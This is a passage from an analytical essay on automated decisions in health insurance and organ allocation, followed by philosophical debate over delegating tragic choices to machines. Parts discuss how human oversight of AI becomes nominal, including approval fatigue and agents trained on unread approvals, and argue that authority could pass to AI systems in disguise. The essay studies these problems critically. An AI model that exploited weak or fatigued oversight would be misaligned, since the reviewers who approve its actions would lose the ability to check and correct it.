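Patients did not see that calculation. Cigna told Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, by letter that a $350 blood test for vitamin D was not "medically necessary", although the test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients seek an outside review, and one company document estimated that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

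Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and denies nobody care, because the review happens after treatment. The second point matters because these patients typically stood to lose a few hundred dollars each rather than a place on a dialysis machine. Alan Muney, the former executive who designed the system, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Some of the tests may well have been unnecessary. PxDx is also much simpler than most of what people now call AI. Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to a lawsuit that it is even an "algorithm".

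Cigna's doctors also made more serious decisions quickly, though not nearly as quickly. According to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, company dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation (a decision on whether to approve treatment in advance). Hospital discharge decisions were supposed to take four and a half minutes. Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that nobody could do the job well in four minutes.

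Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that PxDx had reviewed and denied every named plaintiff's claim, although their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not been used to deny the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after. The court relied on a Cigna medical officer's statement that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter. The three plaintiffs had no such letters and offered no evidence against her account.

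The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes the ruling to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The California court has set a trial for 30 November 2027 and has not ruled on whether signing denials in bulk broke the law. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

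One of the two remaining plaintiffs received a letter saying that PxDx had reviewed his claim. He says he learned of the practice only from ProPublica's article, years later. If both are true, Cigna disclosed the system to him, but he did not understand the disclosure.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth concerns the care that older people receive after leaving hospital. A program called nH Predict estimates what care each patient will need. Plaintiffs with Medicare Advantage plans (privately run alternatives to traditional Medicare) allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth relied on these estimates instead of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for nursing care. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is only "a guide" for families and caregivers and does not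 make coverage decisions.

No court has decided who is right. The plaintiffs' remaining claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on UnitedHealth documents that told members "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the magistrate judge left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for a later stage. She cited a Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suggestive, but an insurer that brings in a new subsidiary can change its rules, staff and targets at the same time, and any of these changes could have raised the rate.

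Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, reports the plaintiffs' allegation that patients who appealed won more than 90 per cent of the time. This is the most quoted figure in the case and the easiest to misread, because it covers only denials that were appealed. By September 2026 people were sharing posts about an AI with "a 90% error rate". Potter (2026) tried to correct them in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

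Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 45 win. That is a 90 per cent success rate, but nobody has checked the other 950 denials. The error rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 4.5 per cent, if those 950 were all right, to 99.5 per cent, if they were all wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true error rate below 90 per cent, but some may be too sick and exhausted to pursue them.

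The documents that the magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce could show more than the appeal figures do about how much authority staff had. They include the program's development goals, the savings UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital, and records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended when care should end. The company does not have to hand over the program's source code. If managers penalised staff for departing from the program's estimate, those staff had little authority, whatever their title, but if they were free to disagree, UnitedHealth's description of the tool as a guide becomes much more believable.

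UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had helped decide to issue notices that coverage would end. Even with every record, it may be hard to say who decided a particular case.

The plaintiffs also argue, in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for their insurance because nH Predict replaced the human review they had paid for. On this theory, a member can be harmed even if the program's output was correct.

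In May the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a whole class of members and required the parties to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In September she let UnitedHealth add a defence and asked the parties to propose further extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026), so those dates may move.

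### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare has seldom required patients to get approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began testing such a requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) that is due to run for six years. The programme covers a short list of services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Technology companies use AI to help review the requests.

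Medicare officials have said that a machine may not refuse a request on its own. A licensed clinician must make any decision that a service fails Medicare's coverage rules, but approvals don't require a clinician. If a company refuses a request, the doctor who made it can resubmit it with more evidence.

This rule requires human review where a mistake would hurt the patient, but the companies have a financial incentive to refuse, because Medicare pays them a share of the spending their reviews avert. Officials adjust the payments for quality, which may restrain a company that refuses too much. When Medicare announced the programme in June 2025, it specified who must make a refusal but not how many files that clinician could handle in a day. A reviewer with the right licence could therefore comply while working as fast as Cigna's doctors, unless auditors checked how reviewers reached their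 decisions.

### A published score for livers

Britain has openly given a formula more power over a scarcer good. Until March 2018, a donated liver usually went to a transplant centre, whose doctors chose among their own patients. Since then, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has offered most livers from donors whose brains have stopped functioning to whichever patient in the country has the highest transplant benefit score. That patient's surgeon can decline the liver but cannot give it to another patient on the ward.

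The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate how much of the next five years the patient would live with this liver and how much without it, then subtracts the second from the first. In an invented example, a woman of 30 would live 4.6 of the next five years with the transplant and 3.4 without it, and a man of 60 would live 4.3 with it and 2.3 without. Her benefit is 1.2 years and his is 2.0, so he gets the liver.

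The dispute is about the five-year limit. The woman might live another 30 years with a new liver, but the formula counts only the first five. Most patients survive most of that period after a transplant, so differences in score come largely from how soon people would die without one, and younger patients often survive longer without a transplant. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that younger patients were waiting longer than older ones. The following year, a group of computer scientists including Arvind Narayanan argued that the longer waits resulted from the score's design, and that a seemingly technical choice had been a decision about whose lives to save.

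Defenders of the score can reply that it prioritises people who will soon die without a transplant, and that predictions over 30 years would be much less reliable. A longer forecast would also favour the young over the old, which many people would call discrimination. In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, this is a tragic choice, and no length of forecast will satisfy everyone.

Publishing the formula made that argument possible. Critics could trace the disadvantage to one of its features, whereas van Terheyden had only a vague letter to go on. The formula was public throughout, but the complaint took about five years to reach a wide audience because the trade-off between old and young was hard to see. A patient who reads a list of 28 inputs does not easily see how a five-year horizon will affect her.

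Few people would say the British surgeon decides which patient gets the liver. An insurer's medical director, by contrast, states in a signed letter that she decided the case.

### Seventy-two seconds per file

A reviewer who worked eight hours a day and received 400 files, each with a recommendation from an AI system, would have 72 seconds for each file. That is 60 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent, but still very little if a file contains test results, a medical history and a letter from the patient's own doctor.

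How many files she decides herself depends on how long she needs to form her own judgement of each one. If she needs 20 minutes, she can judge 24 files in a day. The system in effect decides the other 376, or 94 per cent, though she signs all 400. The table gives the results for other review times.

| Minutes needed to judge a file | Files she can judge in a day | Share the system in effect decides |
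|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 400 | 0% |
| 4 | 120 | 70% |
| 10 | 48 | 88% |
| 20 | 24 | 94% |

The organisation would need 17 reviewers to judge every file at 20 minutes per file. Paying them would cancel much of the saving that led it to buy the system.

The calculation is a little harsh, since a reviewer can notice a glaring mistake, such as a pregnancy test for a man, in a few seconds, and she can divide her time unevenly. If she gave 20 minutes to each of the 20 most doubtful files, she would have about 13 seconds for each of the others. This could be sensible, but somebody has to pick the 20, and if the system picks them, she will not look closely at the files where it is confident and wrong.

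Another solution is to review only refusals, as WISeR does. If the system recommends refusing 40 of the 400 requests, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each. That works reasonably well for an insurer, because a patient whose request is approved has no complaint. It would work badly for the region's dialysis machines, because giving a machine to one patient denies it to another. A reviewer who never questions the 10 acceptances therefore cannot properly review the 15 refusals.

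A better AI system might also summarise each file and cut the review time from 20 minutes to three. The reviewer would then be judging the system's account of the patient. She would catch a bad inference from the facts in the summary, but would not notice a fact the summary left out.

### What a low override rate leaves open

The share of recommendations a reviewer changes does not show whether the system was right or whether she reviewed its recommendations properly. If she changes only 1 per cent, organisations could answer this arithmetic by saying that perhaps the other 99 per cent were right, while critics see the same figure as proof that she approves recommendations without considering them.

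An override rate alone does not show how well a person reviews a system's recommendations. If the system makes four mistakes in 400 files, a careful reviewer who corrects all four and a careless one who changes four files at random both override 1 per cent. If it makes no mistakes, neither the best possible reviewer nor someone who signs without looking ever overrides it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, make this point about approvals generally, and warn against confusing strong performance by the model with ceremonial review. A high override rate is not good evidence of careful review either, because the reviewer may be replacing good recommendations with bad decisions.

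Several measurements would show whether a reviewer who rarely overrides the system is actually checking its work. The most direct is to plant errors, for example by adding 20 files with known mistakes to a month's work, and count how many she catches. Catching 18 would suggest that her review stops most of the system's mistakes, while catching one would suggest that it stops very few. The planted mistakes must resemble the ones the system really makes, and somebody has to remove them before they reach a patient.

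A second test is to have reviewers judge a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation. If they refuse 15 per cent of these but 30 per cent of similar files that arrive with recommendations, the system is changing their decisions. Finding out whether it improves them requires a panel with plenty of time to judge the same files. The panel could also check a random sample of denials that nobody appealed, which would fill the gap in the figures about nH Predict.

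Review times can help too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for reviewers who speed up while approving as much as before, or who take no longer over complicated cases than over simple ones. They caution that employers could use such monitoring to judge and discipline staff, and that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer who knows that her managers want 20 minutes per file can leave a file open that long without reading it.

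None of this shows whether a reviewer is free to act on what she finds. Knowing what happened to the last few people who overrode the system would help show that.

### Laws that require a real decision-maker

Legislators have tried to ensure that the human's role in the decision is more than a formality. The oldest current European rule of this kind, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

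Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a bank can argue that it doesn't apply if an employee approves each of the computer's refusals. European regulators have said that a token gesture is not enough and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that most systems probably fall outside the rule because a human is involved somewhere, and that outsiders may learn little about what that human does. The rule can therefore give organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer.

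In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, can apply even when a person formally makes the final decision. A German woman had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

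This test avoids part of the difficulty with override rates, because a court can assess how strongly a lender draws on a score without establishing whether the score was right. The test does not specify how much reliance is too much. If the region's director reads every file and follows the ranking in 99 cases out of 100, she may be drawing on it heavily or she may just agree with it.

The EU's AI Act goes further and regulates the oversight itself. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits and healthcare. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to their tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training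 and authority.

The Act originally scheduled most of these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess eligibility, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were late.

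Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why the two European laws require different things. If the region's list takes effect only when the director signs it, she is a necessary part of the decision, which many people think Article 22 requires. If the list instead takes effect at noon unless she stops it, the system can run without her and her role is to correct it, which is closer to the oversight in Article 14. Baum and Laux count a required signature as a necessary part of the decision "however routine" it is. A Cigna doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds was therefore necessary to every one of them, despite correcting none, and would satisfy a law that required only a human signature.

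Since January 2025, California law has barred health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision and must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. A tool used in the process may not rely only on data about groups of patients.

The state already required a competent professional to make such denials, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that older rule. The newer law makes it harder to argue that a program that compares codes has done the required review. But it sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of files. A regulator would still have to check whether the person who signed a denial had actually reviewed the file, and would probably need the sort of internal scorecard that ProPublica obtained from Cigna.

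### Can people do what these laws ask?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, doubted that better wording would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and compared them with existing research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably improve when given an explanation.

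Green's second objection was that such policies do harm. Wilson and colleagues quote his warning that the policies let agencies "shirk accountability" for the damage a flawed algorithm causes, because an agency can adopt the algorithm and point to the human who checks it. He proposed that before the public and its representatives approve a system, the agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and then produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The burden of proof would then fall on the agency, which could most easily run the tests with planted errors.

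His first point is stronger than his second. The research he reviewed measured how people perform with algorithmic advice, but his claim that agencies adopt worse algorithms because a human will sign off on the decisions is a prediction about institutions. That prediction fits the experiments on shifting blame, but if an agency would have bought the system anyway, having someone check it may do no harm.

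Several papers from 2026 revive the criticism under other names without adding new data. Wilson and colleagues criticise "humanwashing", a term modelled on greenwashing, for using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They also object to the loop metaphor. An engineer who controls a robot sends instructions back to the machine and sees the result, but a loan officer who approves a refusal usually gets no feedback showing whether she was right.

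The best evidence Wilson and colleagues cite is other researchers' review of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, and the losses appeared mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Where the AI was better than the human, the two together did worse than the AI alone. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes. That goes too far, because a person using a much better model can do worse than the model alone and still do better than she did before. The findings do weigh against keeping a human reviewer to improve accuracy when the system is already the better judge. Keeping one would then need another justification, such as a patient's right to have a person answer for the decision.

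Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for oversight that is effectively nominal. They describe their article as a perspective and do not estimate how common such oversight is. The article is useful for its proposed remedies, which include a minimum time for each safety-critical review, access to the primary evidence, and a named person responsible for the whole system.

Mitchell and colleagues make the most worrying argument, that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. Their argument is a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Operators whose machine does nearly all the work get out of practice, but they have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need practice most. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, which carry out many steps and ask the user for permission along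 the way. Users who get many requests stop reading them, a problem they call approval fatigue. If developers then train the agents on users' approvals, they may reward agents for plans that tired people approved without reading.

They cite other people's studies of lost skills and reliance on automation, users' own reports, and early work suggesting weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. The loss of practice is well documented for older kinds of automation, but the training loop is a hypothesis, and the essay study is weak evidence about a doctor who reviews claims. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine leaves the user to act, whereas an agent acts and asks her to authorise it.

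Some of their proposals would help the region's director. She could record her own view of a patient before seeing the ranking, rank some patients without the system to keep in practice, and hand over to a colleague when she is tired. Each of these takes time, so a hospital that has given her ten minutes to sign the list would first have to give her longer.

These papers mostly concern the reviewer. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, which also presents an argument without new data, Ji (2026) objects that research on oversight focuses on the professional and neglects the person whose life the decision affects. That person needs a chance to understand and question the decision. Van Terheyden had that chance because he was a doctor, suspected that nobody had read his file, and kept appealing for months over $350.

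## Philosophical arguments over giving tragic choices to machines

Most of the critics and legislators discussed so far want a human being to decide in fact as well as in name. One reason is accountability. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the argument that nobody can ever hold a computer accountable, so a computer must never make a management decision. Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, accepts the premise but thinks it can be a reason to let machines make tragic choices, because a machine feels nothing and a person who makes such a choice may suffer guilt and blame that she does not deserve.

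### Three ways to live with a tragic choice

Danaher uses "tragic choice" in the philosophers' sense of a conflict of obligations that leaves a moral remainder. He follows Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire more than conflicts of belief. If you believe you married on a Friday and then learn it was a Saturday, you drop the first belief. If you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, you may still wish you had seen New York. Danaher adds that Williams need not be right, because even if every conflict has a correct answer, people who are unsure of it will still feel the strain.

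Suppose the region's medical director must choose 10 of the 25 dialysis patients herself. She might convince herself that the other 15 were never suitable, a response Danaher calls illusionism. This spares her distress and lets her keep working, since a doctor who dwelt on every refusal might never decide anything. But it depends on ignoring the truth, and it may fail if she is repeatedly reminded of it. Danaher considers it the least morally attractive response.

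Someone facing a tragic choice might pass it to somebody else, which can settle disputes as well as spare feelings. Danaher borrows from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that authorities serve people by reasoning on their behalf, and imagines two farmers who cannot agree on a fair way to divide a field. An arbitrator who only told them to divide it fairly would not help. Delegation also shifts the burden to somebody else. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare other users from seeing traumatic posts but find the work very stressful. People who always delegate may lose the capacity for moral judgment.

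Or she might choose the 10 herself and accept that she must answer for it, which Danaher calls responsibilisation. Many people would think this the best course, because she would be facing the facts and exercising her judgment. But Danaher worries that observers blame too readily. Whatever she does, some of them would have chosen differently and may want to punish her.

### What a machine changes

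The director can delegate the choice to a machine so that nobody has to suffer over it, but this works only if people accept a responsibility gap. If residents look for a human to blame after each death, the burden returns to the director. Danaher therefore wants people to agree beforehand that nobody has a personal duty to make the choice, so that there is no basis for blaming anyone afterwards.

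He limits the claim to tragic choices, and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable and responsive to the moral trade-offs involved. He also requires that people keep enough hard choices for themselves to stay in practice. The argument would fail, he accepts, for a machine that could suffer, though he thought no existing machine could.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in 2022, found content moderation a good example. If software could do the job as well as people, it would spare human moderators great harm, and she thought the same might be true of reviewing police body-camera footage. She still expected to keep arguing that lawmakers should close accountability gaps.

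The example supports a weaker conclusion than Danaher's. Moderators suffer mainly from looking at the material, and software could screen it while the company remained fully responsible for its rules. Sparing people this work therefore does not require a responsibility gap. To show that a gap is worth having, Danaher needs cases where the burden comes from having to answer for the choice.

### Is the burden worth removing?

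Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) think Danaher relies too much on distress. They argue that it is bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing even if they feel no guilt and nobody finds out. Suppose your daughter and another girl are in hospital after a fight that one of them wrongfully started, and nobody will ever learn which. You would still hope, for your daughter's sake, that she didn't start it. Likewise, if officials and an AI system would wrongly refuse the same number of benefit claims, a government has some reason to prefer the AI, because then no official does wrong.

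One objection is that the officials would also lose the credit for their correct decisions. Munch and colleagues reply with an example about screening job applicants. You could judge two applications correctly, or judge three correctly and reject a fourth out of racial prejudice. If a right decision counted for +10 and a wrong one for −10, both cases would total +20, yet most people would prefer the first. But that preference comes mostly from the prejudice, just as our reaction to the story of Anna comes mostly from the wrongful attack. A director who chooses between two patients in good faith has done nothing comparable, even if she chooses badly. The argument is strongest for replacing malicious officials, but protecting the applicants is already a better reason to replace them.

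In the 2026 article *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues instead that somebody ought to carry the burden. When a judge imposes a life sentence or an insurer refuses life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves a decision-maker who grasps what it will mean for her. Susienka calls this "recognition respect", the respect owed to people simply as moral agents, and thinks a machine cannot give it even when its decision is correct. On this view, removing the director's unease is a loss because that unease is part of treating the patient properly.

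Susienka identifies something that counting errors would not capture. But a decision-maker who feels the weight of a choice does not always treat people better. The British kidney specialists who lied to older patients did so partly to ease their own discomfort. Susienka also accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer a machine. And part of what she wants could still be possible if a machine made the choice, since a doctor could sit down with a refused patient, explain what happened and listen.

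### Would a lottery do as well?

If the aim is to spare people the choice, they hardly need AI, because they can draw lots, as three sailors might on a raft that can carry only two. Danaher takes this objection from work by Perry and Zarsky, who argued that institutions should often choose at random when the claims on each side seem equally strong and time is short.

Danaher's first reply, that computers can run very large lotteries, concedes the point, because a computer that draws names is only a convenient way to hold a lottery. His second reply is better. Often the claims are unequal, or there are too many considerations for anyone to hold in mind, as when a government divides money among hospitals. In such cases people want a method that weighs reasons, and a lottery ignores them.

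This reply creates a difficulty for the rest of Danaher's argument. The more strongly the reasons favour one option, the more wrong a decision can be, and the stranger it is to say that nobody should answer for it. A lottery is enough when two patients have equal claims. But if one has a much stronger claim and the machine picks the other, people outside the rejected patient's family will also want an explanation. That leaves Danaher with the cases in between, where some options are clearly bad and several others are defensible. Most health budgets may fit that description, so the reply still has force, but a committee could settle many of them by ruling out the bad options and drawing lots among the rest.

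### Does whoever delegates stay responsible?

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision to a machine lose none of their responsibility for the result. In Danaher's version of his example, managers let a machine divide a hospital's resources, and something goes wrong. On this argument, using the machine does not excuse them, because they would have been responsible if they had divided the resources themselves. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) similarly argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* that clinicians who let software run a weighted lottery are as responsible for the outcome as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board.

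Danaher gives three replies. First, the decision to delegate is separate from the decision that follows, and can be blameless even when the later decision is not, just as the farmers are not to blame for how the arbitrator divides the field. Second, people who understand that a choice is tragic should be slow to blame whoever delegated it. Third, nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a true dilemma, so delegation removes no responsibility that anyone should have had.

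The arbitrator is a poor comparison because both farmers agreed to use him and can ask him for his reasons, while the region's patients did not choose the machine and may get no reasons from it. The other two replies concern blame more than responsibility. Munch and colleagues usefully separate whether somebody is responsible, whether others could fittingly hold her responsible, and whether they do. A manager who made a reasonable choice may deserve no punishment but may still owe an explanation.

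The third reply also excuses people who make the choice without a machine. If nobody should answer for the outcome of a dilemma, the director is blameless when she chooses the patients herself, and using the machine does not improve her moral position. It can only help people to stop blaming her. Danaher hopes that machines will disrupt the habit of blame, but this is a prediction about psychology. His concession about Williams weakens the reply further, because a choice that merely seems tragic may have a right answer that somebody ought to have found.

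Lang and colleagues think Di Nucci's argument misses some cases. They imagine a radiologist who suspects cancer but defers to an AI system with a better record than his own. The system is wrong, and the patient dies. He could not have predicted the error or known why it happened, so it seems unfair to blame him for everything. But he and his hospital chose to rely on a system whose reasoning they could not see. Lang and colleagues describe this as voluntary blindness, and conclude that those who adopt such a system should share the responsibility that would otherwise fall on no one. The hospital and its staff would explain decisions to patients and answer for harm, while developers would try to anticipate and correct errors.

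This answers Danaher's fear of scapegoats while still giving the family someone to talk to. A practical weakness is that developers who do not know why a system failed can promise only in general terms to prevent a repeat. But it puts responsibility in roughly the right place. Radanliev, in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, likewise traces ethical failures of AI to human design choices and weak accountability, while accepting that opacity complicates matters. Di Nucci is right that delegation does not end responsibility, though it can change what people have to answer for.

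### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, explain how delegation can become a way of avoiding questions. They imagine the head of a university department who has the power to abolish a subject but does not want to face its supporters. She appoints a committee of people who she knows want to abolish it, and afterwards says that the committee decided. Their definition of agency laundering has five conditions:

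- She is morally responsible for the matter.
- She gives some other person, body or process a part in causing the outcome.
- She presents it as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
- In doing so, she obscures how far she caused the outcome herself.
- As a result, she fails to account properly for something she is responsible for.

The last condition separates her from a colleague who foresees the same result but appoints a committee because she believes in democratic government. The colleague owes the department only an explanation of why she set up the committee, and she can give it honestly.

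Rubel and colleagues find a real case of laundering in Houston, where the school district used a company's secret formula to rate teachers. Over three years, the district removed 20 to 25 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective. It told teachers that it would not correct an individual score because it would then have to pay to recalculate everyone's. A court agreed that the system violated the teachers' right to due process.

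Danaher replies that if nobody should have to answer for a tragic choice, nothing of value is being laundered. This is his weakest reply, because it conflicts with his own starting point. A tragic choice leaves a moral remainder, which includes an explanation owed to the losers. Laundering deprives them of it even if nobody deserves blame. Rubel and colleagues also point out that claiming a responsibility gap can be a way of laundering. For example, a manufacturer might sell a poorly tested robot toy and then excuse itself by saying that nobody could have predicted what the toy would learn.

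His other replies are more practical. He agrees that dishonest people will describe ordinary decisions as tragic, and Houston could have done so, since every dismissal sets a teacher's livelihood against pupils' education. He therefore wants people to discuss, openly and in advance, whether a choice really is tragic and whether the benefits of delegating it justify the loss of human agency. If something still goes badly wrong, a public insurance fund could compensate the victims without anyone having to prove fault, though it would not tell them what happened. The open discussion does more to meet the objection, because it would make the region's managers more like the democratic head of department.

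### Do algorithms bring trade-offs into the open?

Danaher's last objection comes from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argued that algorithms make trade-offs harder to ignore. The background is a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Researchers then showed that several reasonable standards of fairness cannot all hold at once.

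Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, a program labels 80 per cent of future reoffenders high-risk, and 80 per cent of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend. In the first group it labels 50 people, 40 of them correctly, so it mislabels 10 of the 50 who will not reoffend, or 20 per cent. In the second it labels 20 people, 16 of them correctly, so it mislabels 4 of the 80 who will not reoffend, or 5 per cent. People who will not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be mislabelled if they are in the first group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, its designers can equalise this error rate only by giving up one of the other two equalities.

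A judge who relies on experience makes a compromise of this kind without stating it, and perhaps without noticing. Kleinberg and colleagues thought programmers would have to specify the compromise precisely, so people could see it and argue about it. If they are right, machines make illusionism harder and leave people with more responsibility.

Susienka's article gives a reason to doubt the second step. She disputes that AI decisions are objective, because people choose the data, the cut-offs and what counts as success, and outsiders seldom see them do it. A bank may design its credit program mainly to avoid bad loans, accepting that it will turn away some reliable borrowers. In 2024 Google added hidden instructions to its Gemini image generator to make it show a range of people. The public noticed when it produced racially diverse German soldiers in 1943 uniforms, but might have taken a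 less absurd result as neutral.

Kleinberg and colleagues are right that somebody has to settle the trade-off, but the public may not see it. Even though Britain published its liver score, years passed before people argued about age. Danaher replies that designers can train a system on examples so that neither they nor its users can tell how it weighs competing considerations. He grants that other designs expose trade-offs, which can be an advantage, but he thinks an opaque system is sometimes better in tragic cases because it keeps the drawbacks of delegating small.

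### Can a public openly choose not to see?

This defence of opacity is compatible with Danaher's demand for open discussion before anyone delegates the choice if people discuss whether to use the machine and agree not to look at how it weighs the patients against one another.

People do make agreements like this. *AI and the responsibility gap* (2023), a reader's letter in the Irish Times, gives the example of firing squads, whose members could each think that they might not have fired the fatal shot. By tradition, one rifle holds a blank. The arrangement works even if everybody knows about it, because it conceals only whose bullet killed the prisoner. A region could similarly announce that 15 patients will go without dialysis, without publishing their individual scores.

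Hiding the weights themselves is harder to justify. Danaher says that people should delegate only if they are confident that the system engages with the moral trade-offs. Residents who cannot see how it treats age or disability have little basis for that confidence. They could ask for tests, but good tests would reveal the weights. Anyone allowed to submit the same patient's details twice, changing only the age from 50 to 60, would learn how much the extra ten years lowered the patient's priority. To keep the system opaque, the council would have to forbid such tests or suppress the results. Even then, a journalist with records of several years of decisions might work out the pattern.

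Residents also cannot accept everything in advance. Someone who does not know whether she will ever need dialysis could reasonably agree not to see patients' scores, but she would not be agreeing to a bias she does not suspect. If the system puts disabled patients last because such patients died sooner in its training data, she did not approve that by voting to keep the scores hidden. Most voters will also be healthy, so they would be sparing themselves discomfort by keeping the few who are denied dialysis from learning why.

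Danaher could answer that visible weights would bring the burden back, because once residents know that a patient loses three points for every ten years of age, keeping that rule becomes their decision. This is probably true, but then their relief depends on avoiding a fact they could easily discover, which is very close to the illusionism he ranks lowest. Mechanic's case for discretion does not justify hiding a machine's weights either, because it rests on what doctors learn about each patient, and doing so gives the machine no more information. Calabresi and Bobbitt valued honesty because it lets people know what they are accepting, and hidden weights would prevent that.

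An open vote also makes it harder to say that nobody is responsible. Residents who debate the matter and decide not to see the weights have deliberately chosen ignorance, and Lang and colleagues would hold them responsible for it. Danaher can fairly reply that answering for the choice of a system is a lighter burden than answering for each death. But residents would have that lighter burden even if they could see the weights, so it is not a reason to hide the weights.

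A more defensible arrangement would let the machine rank the patients and keep individual scores private, but make public the machine's objective and how it treats age and disability. The director would not have to choose who dies, and a refused patient could still find out which rule had counted against her. Susienka would object that no human had made the decision, but she too wants the public to settle where people should have a right to a human decision. Residents cannot settle that well if they have already agreed not to look at how the machine ranks patients.

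## Whether human authority could pass to AI in disguise

If the region's residents voted not to look at how a machine ranks patients, they would at least have voted. People might also lose authority to AI systems without a vote or any other open decision. The argument that this could happen has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people treat a human being's final say over certain decisions as something nobody should sell.
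2. Organisations gain a lot by letting AI systems decide.
3. Organisations that want the gain from a taboo trade-off, and fear blame for making it openly, tend to disguise it.
4. They have ways of disguising a transfer of authority.
5. Authority can therefore pass to AI systems without anybody openly deciding to give it up.

The conclusion is only that human authority can pass to AI in disguise. Showing that this is happening would also require finding organisations that have given up authority and hidden the fact, and ruling out other explanations for what they did.

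### Is the final say for sale?

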